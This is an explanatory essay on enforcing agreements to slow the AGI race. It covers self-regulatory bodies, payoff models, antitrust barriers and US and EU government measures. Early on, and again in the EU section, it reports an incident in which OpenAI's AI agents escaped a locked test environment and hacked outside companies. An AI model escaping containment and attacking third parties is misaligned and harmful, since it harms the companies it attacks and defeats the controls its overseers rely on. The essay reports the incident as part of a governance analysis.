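# State enforcement of agreements to slow the AGI race, and the problem of military participation

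## The race, the proposed agreements and the actors

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. Researchers have proposed agreements to slow this work since 2017, and the heads of several of those companies began to do the same in 2026. Such an agreement holds only if breaking it would leave a party worse off than keeping it. Only governments can impose some of the penalties needed to ensure this, such as seizing chips or closing a data centre by force. But governments also command armed forces, which may want AGI for themselves, so governments may have their own reasons to join the race even though only they have the power to stop it.

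An AGI race is a competition to build AGI first in which each party has a reason to put speed before safety. Ordinary rivalry over price or quality is not a race in this sense. The pressure comes from the belief that second place is worth little. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) gave the usual reason for this belief in *Avoiding the Precipice*. They expected the first system's capabilities to grow exponentially, so that others would struggle to catch up.

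Exponential growth alone does not produce that result. If two developers both double their capabilities every six months, a follower who starts six months behind stays six months behind. The lag widens only if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. Theft and imitation help the follower catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as beating OpenAI "at its own game", so an early lead in this industry has not been permanent so far. But a company or a general staff that expects to lose everything by coming second will hurry even if it is wrong.

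### Where the question came from

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of such a race in 2016. The next year GoodAI, a Prague company working on general AI, and the AI Roadmap Institute, which it had founded, began holding workshops on how to avoid a race. At the first, on 29 May 2017, six participants listed the actors who might take part and sketched how events could unfold. Afanasjeva and colleagues reported a worry that a race would tempt key players to skimp on safety and break agreements they had already made. Rosa (2017), in *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo*, listed the same danger after a second meeting that October. The remedies from Prague were mild: open safety research, an anonymous helpline for developers, and cooperation that starts with low stakes and builds trust. Afanasjeva and colleagues proposed no penalty for a party that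 agreed to cooperate and raced anyway.

G Gordon Worley proposed penalties in his entry for a prize competition on race avoidance that GoodAI had planned for January 2018. He called for a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that an industry sets up to make and apply rules for its members. The SRO would inspect developers, impose contractual fines, turn public opinion against cheats, have members share discoveries and require the shutdown of any AGI that a company built outside the agreement. In his worked example, the penalties had to exceed $2 trillion. Worley conceded that states might need to enforce some of these measures, and that this complicates matters because militaries may be racing too. He suggested pairing the SRO with an intergovernmental organization, a body that states create by treaty, but did not take the problem further.

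He did not say which measures need a state. Shutdown surely does, since a company that has just won the race has little reason to obey a trade body. Contractual fines do too, though less obviously, because if a member refuses to pay, the SRO must sue in a state's courts. A private body can do little more on its own than criticize members publicly and expel them.

### Why it became practical in 2026

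On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to the text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they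 named no rival state and did not mention verification. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, called for "credible, verifiable international coordination" in a separate statement. By one count that thezvi quotes, the signatories made up only about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter.

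On 12 September that chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow improvements to their models, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of its time, would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard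 it is to verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI also backed the call, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had dissented two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI.

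### Checking and punishing

A restraint agreement is any agreement among companies or states to slow, limit or stop the development of more capable AI. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the agreement. Enforcement means making a breach worse for a party than compliance, or making it impossible. For example, an inspector can verify an agreement by counting the chips in a data centre, and a regulator can enforce it by fining the owner or cutting off the power.

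Amodei's evaluators do the inspector's job. He compared them with the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because a government can punish the bank. Karpf is right about the voluntary version of the scheme. An evaluator who finds a broken promise can report it, but someone else has to act on the report. The scheme's first months partly support Karpf's point. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had let evaluators in without the full access they had promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. If this one commentator's judgement is correct, the companies faced no penalty for the shortfall because nobody had the authority to impose one.

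Verification without enforcement could be enough for a company that would gladly slow down if it were sure its rivals had done so. Penalties are needed as well as verification for any company or state that would use its rivals' restraint to get ahead.

An actor defects if it races while bound by an agreement not to, whereas a holdout never joined the agreement and so cannot be penalized under it. If every American developer signed a pact and the armed forces then opened their own laboratory, that laboratory would break no promise, and the companies' SRO would have no authority over it.

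### Three kinds of agreement

Restraint agreements differ in who makes the promise, and the checking and punishing change with it.

| Agreement | Who promises | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among companies | Developers, to one another | Outside evaluators or an SRO's inspectors | Fellow members, through contractual fines, publicity or expulsion |
| Between a state and its companies | Developers, to the state, by consent or under a statute | A regulator, auditors or evaluators with legal powers | The state, through fines, licences or orders to withdraw a model |
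| Between states | Governments, to one another | Intelligence services, or an intergovernmental organization such as the International Atomic Energy Agency | Other governments, through sanctions, export controls, a return to racing or force |

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose an agreement among companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails. Such an agreement could take effect quickly because no parliament has to act, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, named antitrust as one of the obstacles. So even a purely private agreement may need a government's permission before the question of enforcing it arises.

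An agreement between a state and its companies has the penalties built in. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were off the market for several weeks to comply with US export controls, which is more than any SRO could have achieved. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Congress would be legislating for companies, and whether such a law also covered the government's own laboratories would depend on its wording. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a voluntary relative of the same idea. ("Super intelligence" has since then been the US government's official term for AI of every kind; elsewhere "superintelligence"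 means AI far beyond AGI.)

No court can compel either side to keep an agreement between states. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Any promise to slow down would come later. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, while keeping export controls on chips. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. His essay argues against racing, but this same reasoning drives the race. It may still be sound. Thezvi takes him to be objecting to an American pause that China does not join, and asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. An agreement between states depends on the answer, because good verification and a credible penalty could address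 the fear that a rival will not stop, but not a government's wish to stay ahead whatever the rival does. The Chinese press already suspects Washington of wanting to stay ahead in this way.

### Limits on building and limits on use

A limit on development restricts what anyone may build. It might cap the compute (specialized chips and the calculations they run) used to train one model, or the share of AI research done by AI systems. A limit on use restricts only what the owner may do with the finished system. The standard example is a rule that a weapon may kill only after a human decides that it should.

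Armed forces have good reason to treat limits on use differently from limits on development. An army that accepts a limit on use keeps the system, and its government can drop the rule if a war goes badly. A limit on development would leave the army without the system when war comes, and it could not quickly make up the lost time. States will therefore probably accept limits on use and refuse limits on development, though this is an inference from their incentives and is little guide to what any particular government will do. This would not help slow the race, because limits on use do not slow development.

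A state may resist even limits on use when someone else writes them. Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of those two companies then urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen such restrictions. The dispute was over a supplier's terms, and a government might well choose to adopt a rule that it would not accept from a contractor.

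Musk's version of pacing falls between the two limits. Outlook India reported that, after endorsing Amodei's call, he said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. That would keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but a defence ministry could still buy it privately.

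## How large a penalty would keep companies to an agreement

Worley, in *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (2018), supposes that two companies can each build AGI for $1 trillion and that the market for it is worth $4 trillion. If one company gets there first, it takes the whole market and nets $3 trillion, while the other loses the $1 trillion it spent. If they arrive together, they split the market and net $1 trillion each. If they agree to arrive together and take care over safety, each must then decide whether to keep the agreement or race in secret. The table gives the payoffs in trillions of dollars, with company A's first.

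| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its promise, A nets $3 trillion by racing and $1 trillion by cooperating. If B races, A nets $1 trillion by racing and loses $1 trillion by cooperating. Racing earns A $2 trillion more than cooperating in either case, so even a penalty that is certain to be imposed must exceed $2 trillion to make A cooperate. These figures are invented, but the penalty needed depends only on the size of the market. Both companies pay the development cost whatever they choose, so the gain from racing is always half the market. A $10 trillion market would need a penalty above $5 trillion.

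The table resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. It differs in that two companies that both race net $1 trillion each, the same as if both cooperated. All the harm falls on other people, and Worley puts it in a separate table, where humanity's payoff is minus infinity if either company races and plus infinity if neither does. On these payoffs, the companies have no reason to sign, because they earn the same with the agreement as without it and signing exposes them to a $2 trillion penalty. They would need a motive that the table leaves out, such as fear of legislation or of the disaster itself.

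*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also accounts for the risk that an AI's makers fail to control it, which it assumes would ruin winner and loser alike. If that outcome is likely enough and bad enough, each side prefers to pause as long as the other does, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, for example, the chance of it must exceed 10 per cent. The post concludes that a treaty would then have to assure each side that the other is complying, but would not strictly need enforcement.

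Suppose we add the same fear to Worley's numbers, so that any racing, by one company or both, brings a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each company the equivalent of $30 trillion, an expected loss of $3 trillion. A company that races alone now nets zero on average, less than the $1 trillion it would earn by cooperating, so it needs no penalty if it trusts its rival to cooperate. But if the rival is already racing, the company faces the same expected loss whatever it does, and racing is still worth $2 trillion more than holding back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives this "cancellation effect" for a race that is already under way. The size of the disaster does not affect the decision to go first, because it lowers the leader's and the follower's payoffs equally. Fear of disaster can therefore keep companies to an agreement they trust,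 but not if they believe a race has already begun.

### When cheating can go unnoticed

Inspectors may miss a company that races in secret. If they catch it with probability p and the fine is F, its expected fine is p × F, and it will keep its promise only if that exceeds $2 trillion. The fine must therefore be more than $4 trillion if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than $10 trillion if the chance is 20%.

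The proceeds of the race could not cover such a fine, because the winner's net profit is only 3. A fine that takes all of that profit deters a lone racer only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. It cannot deter a company that expects its rival to race too. That company would net 1 from racing and lose 1 by cooperating, so it would still do better to race even if it were certain to forfeit all its profit. A company with other assets could pay more, but raising the fine beyond the point of bankruptcy adds no deterrence.

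Tan would require developers to deposit capital with an independent custodian in advance. A developer would forfeit its deposit by deploying AGI without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed, so the penalty would not depend on anyone surviving to collect it. To make a company as cautious as a planner who counts the losses of both sides, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin, and Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much. Smaller deposits would still deter to some degree, though Tan accepts that a company that expects AGI to bring it strategic dominance might willingly forfeit one.

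Sharing the prize would cost less than a penalty. If the winner in Worley's game had to give the loser $2 trillion, each company would end up with $1 trillion whether it won or lost, and neither would gain by racing. The winner could afford the payment out of its $3 trillion profit. The payment would depend on winning, so nobody would have to prove that the winner had cheated. Tan finds that such a "windfall clause" must give the second-placed company more as the danger rises. With a development cost of 1 and a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each side 10, Tan's formula gives the second-placed company 40 per cent of the prize. But the clause is a contract, and it may be hard to enforce against a company that has just built AGI.

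Governments could instead close a secret project before it succeeds. If they do so on the eve of success, the company loses the $1 trillion it spent instead of making $3 trillion. This is equivalent to a $4 trillion fine, but nobody has to collect it. If p is the chance of detection, a company racing against a rival that keeps its promise now expects 3 − 4p trillion dollars, which is less than the $1 trillion it would earn honestly once p passes one-half. (If the closure comes early, the company saves some of its costs, and the necessary chance of detection rises towards two-thirds.) If the chance of detection is only one in five, even closure does not deter racing. The remaining option is to control the supply of chips, so that a company lacks the compute to race even if inspectors would not detect it.

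### Which of Worley's levers need a state

Worley expects that an SRO would have to combine several of its five levers to be sure the penalty exceeds $2 trillion. The levers differ a good deal in what they require.

| Lever | Effect on a company that races | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Raises the chance of detection but costs the racer nothing by itself | A private body alone, while members let inspectors in |
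| Contractual penalties | Take money, up to what the company can pay | Courts, unless the money is already on deposit |
| Social sanctions | Drive away some customers, staff and investors | A private body alone |
| Shared discoveries | Shrink any lead and give members something to lose | A private body alone, if competition law permits |
| Forced shutdown | Takes away the prize | State force |

Inspection depends partly on the state. A member that races in secret will open the sites it has declared and keep quiet about the others. The SRO can sue for access that a contract promises, but searching a building that nobody has admitted to owning requires the police. Social sanctions are also weak, because they can't be applied to a member that hasn't been caught, and a member that has already won the race will have a product that its critics want to buy.

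Sharing discoveries is the most promising tool that a private body can use alone, because it rewards restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself, since each side loses something by leaving. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals lies within certain bounds. Sharing can also speed up everyone's work. To address this, Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary body that arranges exchanges of data and compute between developers, charges a fee equal to the extra danger, and spends the money on safety research. Kapelko says the scheme backfires if too much of that research also makes AI more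 capable.

### The company that never signs

All five levers apply only to organizations that have joined the agreement. When Worley posted a summary on the EA Forum as *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation*, a reader asked what would stop the tenth organization from racing if nine out of ten had joined. The reader suspected that the agreement might encourage the tenth to stay out, because restrictions on the other nine would improve its chance of being first.

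Worley replied that members could share ideas through patent agreements or a secure forum for trade secrets, which outsiders could not do. Outsiders might face social and perhaps legal penalties. The SRO could also act as a cartel and lock outsiders out of the market, as many professional groups do.

In Worley's own example, the benefits of membership would have to be worth more than $2 trillion to each company, because that is what an outsider gains by racing while the others hold back. Kapelko's condition for a club that expels cheats is easier to meet. A developer obeys if its share of the fee saved by dodging the club on one deal is worth less than all the future deals it would lose. Diamond dealers and the medieval Maghribi traders policed themselves in this way, though Kapelko admits that expulsion is a weak threat until the club has enough members. But the cheat in that model only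 wants to save a fee. A company that expects to own the whole market next year would not fear expulsion as traders do, because it would no longer need the other members.

The comparison with professional groups also supports the objector. Worley lists the American Medical Association and the American Bar Association among existing SROs, but professions can keep outsiders from practising because the law requires a licence. Without such a law, nine AI companies could refuse to deal with the tenth, but they could not stop customers from buying from it, and a joint boycott would itself risk a competition case. Worley partly concedes this, telling the reader that an SRO would be a step towards legal oversight, a ready-made body that governments could officially put in charge. That is a good reason to set one up early, but an SRO with that power would no longer be voluntary.

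### A race in which safety is a matter of degree

Worley's companies either race or cooperate, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams.

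Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the added risk to those wins reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), or teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and its own safety level matters only if it does.

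Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge of capabilities generally make the race more dangerous. But when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. And when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams slightly reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against many. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a more fragmented industry is more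 dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed.

Armstrong and colleagues' teams lose as much from a disaster as anyone, which is the only reason they take precautions, whereas the companies in Worley's payoff table lose nothing. Armstrong and colleagues can therefore recommend merging teams and building trust, while Worley has to look for $2 trillion in penalties. In the Armstrong model, halving the enmity between five teams that know nothing of one another's capabilities cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

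Worley and Armstrong and colleagues also consider different kinds of information that companies might have about each other. Worley wants each company to see that the other is cooperating. Armstrong and colleagues warn that teams take more risks when they can see one another, but their teams learn who is ahead and have no agreement to check. An inspector could certify that a member is within the agreed limit without revealing how close it is to AGI, which would give Worley the assurance he wants and avoid much of the danger Armstrong and colleagues describe.

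Knowing who is ahead may not be so harmful either. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that this knowledge has two opposing effects on states racing for a dangerous military technology, one of which is that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong model, objected that a real developer can change its safety effort during the race, and might raise it sharply on learning that its work had become dangerous. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also point out that Armstrong's race is static, so developers cannot observe and respond to their rivals.

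*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the leading AI is ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. There is no regulator, so the only penalty for racing is that the rival races too, but this can be enough. When the risk is high relative to what a firm gains by pulling ahead, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Hidden progress then makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can conceal its models for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed. When the risk is low, firms that care only about profit race even if they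 can see everything their rivals do. They count disaster only as lost profit, so a risk that is small to them may still be far too large for everyone else. In that case, the penalty has to come from outside the industry.

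## The state as enforcer against its own companies

A government can penalize a company that never joined an agreement, because a statute binds every developer in its territory. If nine of ten companies joined a self-regulatory organization (SRO), the SRO could only try to tempt or shut out the tenth, whereas a statute would hold all ten to the same rules. A government can also search premises and demand records. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A government can also close a project by force, and it can allow companies to cooperate in ways that competition law would otherwise forbid.

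These powers mostly apply only within a state's own borders. Andrea Miotti, whose group ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, warned in the online magazine Persuasion that without government intervention nobody can stop "a different company, or country" from rushing ahead. Domestic law can deal with the company, but Miotti relies on the supply chain to stop the country. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC needs, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of the chips. A few governments acting together could deny this hardware to a foreign developer, though Miotti expects their control to weaken within years as algorithms and chips become more efficient.

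### Why competition law stands in the way

American law treats an agreement between competitors to slow down much as it treats an agreement to raise prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, without hearing any justification, and these include agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has this form, because competitors promise one another to stop developing and releasing products.

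A safety defence may fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that nobody could defend a restraint by arguing that competition was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it that it could face years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

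The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead compares several versions of the pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If each company decides for itself to stop, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact risks being condemned as illegal per se. A scheme in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor falls in between, because one company's failed test still holds back another's product. The features that make a pause hold, such as notice to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating, also help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

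Worley's contractual fines are an extreme case, because a clause setting a $2 trillion penalty for launching early would give a plaintiff very strong evidence of an illegal agreement. The SRO also probably couldn't collect the fine, since courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts.

Within days of Amodei's September essay, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also called xAI). Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported on 21 September that the plaintiffs accused the companies of coordinating to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers. The claim may fail, but any subscriber can apparently try to make a slowdown expensive by suing, whether or not the government supports the slowdown.

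### Who could give permission

Amodei had asked the US government for what he called a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, answered on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He argued that regulation keeps newcomers out, and an exemption would then let the established companies collude while protected from new competition. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere, which would be among the companies shut out, made a similar complaint.

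The request seems to have grown. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* on 7 October that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse the same day in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to discuss it.

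Officials have mostly agreed with Lehane. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced antitrust law under Biden, also saw no need for an exemption. Woodward alluded, as a model, to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. But as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, that statement covers technical matters such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and does not settle whether rivals may agree on release dates or the pace of development. The officials have reassured companies about talking to each other, which was never the main legal danger, but have said little to help those that want to slow down together.

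Even favorable guidance would only partly protect companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. The Justice Department and the FTC had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). The Justice Department can also issue a "business review letter" giving its view of one proposed arrangement. A letter or guideline can persuade a judge, but it covers only the agency's enforcement decisions, so private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue.

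Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to judge research ventures under the rule of reason and protects qualifying ventures from triple damages. It currently excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. Felstead would extend it to restrictions that are tied to a specific danger, limited in time and subject to review.

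Many antitrust specialists distrust that approach. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed experts about agreements to slow the rollout of AI. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and many welcomed guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety. A third expert said the right policy was to regulate developers directly.

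That third answer fits Felstead's view of the cleanest solution. If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a set threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, and nobody could call that a conspiracy. The surest way for a government to permit a slowdown is therefore to require one, which makes its willingness to do so more important.

### The same problem in Europe

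A US antitrust waiver would not bind the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including limits on technical development, and makes them void. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. An AI pact would slow a dangerous technology rather than one that reduces pollution, which ought to count in its favour. But the case establishes that an agreement between rivals to limit technology can be an illegal cartel even if it does not fix prices.

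Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks companies could lawfully hold carefully structured talks on common safety standards if the talks did not keep competitors out of the market. An agreement that limited output or protected established companies would be harder to defend. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, remarks that Amodei can seek an American waiver but Europe "has nobody to ask". This is slightly too strong, because the Commission issues informal letters on novel questions, though these do not bind national courts.

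European officials disagreed about the goal itself. On 15 September Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that an agreement to slow development was not very realistic because someone would always want to accelerate (El Correo Gallego, 2026, *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global*). She preferred international safety rules. A day later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to convene the developers to discuss how public authorities could help them control the pace of frontier development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). On the 17th Perlman (2026) reported the EU antitrust chief's view that competition reduces the risk from AI, in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita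 and colleagues, however, more competitors generally make the race more dangerous, so an antitrust authority that broke up a slowdown to keep the market competitive could increase the risk.

### What governments have done so far

Governments can limit the speed of development, set safety conditions for models, or decide who gets access to them. Only the first necessarily slows the race. A developer can meet a safety condition or turn away some customers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

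| Measure | Date | Legal force | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force from 1 January 2026 | Binding | Safety conditions, mainly through disclosure |
| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Safety conditions, and who gets early access |
| US export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Binding | Access |
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | Binding | Safety conditions, and access to the EU market |
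| Sanders bill | Introduced 23 September 2026 | None unless Congress passes it | Speed |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | None | Safety conditions |

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models before release. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to measure the hacking ability of AI models with classified tests. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and to let the government help select those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, stresses how much machinery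 the order creates despite being voluntary. That machinery might make a compulsory scheme easier to introduce later. For now, the order can delay a release by only about a month, and only if the developer agrees.

Ten days later the Commerce Department reportedly used compulsion, placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had released on 9 June. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the department required Anthropic to deny access to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it could not separate them by nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and the models returned. The government acted within days of the models' release and needed no new statute. But the controls governed only who could use two finished models, and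 did not forbid Anthropic to train another.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed the calls to slow down but does not meet them. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). No court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. His displeasure may matter, given what happened to Anthropic in June, but it is a poor substitute for a rule because nobody can know in advance what will cause it.

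The European Union has the strongest permanent powers. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* reported that a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that the Commission had sent its first requests for information and that companies were obliged to comply. However, Huijts finds that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of this kind in July. A company could also build a much more capable system only for its own researchers, which is how recursive self-improvement would begin, and the Commission could not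 withdraw that system from sale because it would never have been sold.

California's statute does cover some of what happens inside the company. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Both that sum and 3 per cent of turnover are far below the penalties in Worley's example, though neither law is meant to deter a company from winning the race.

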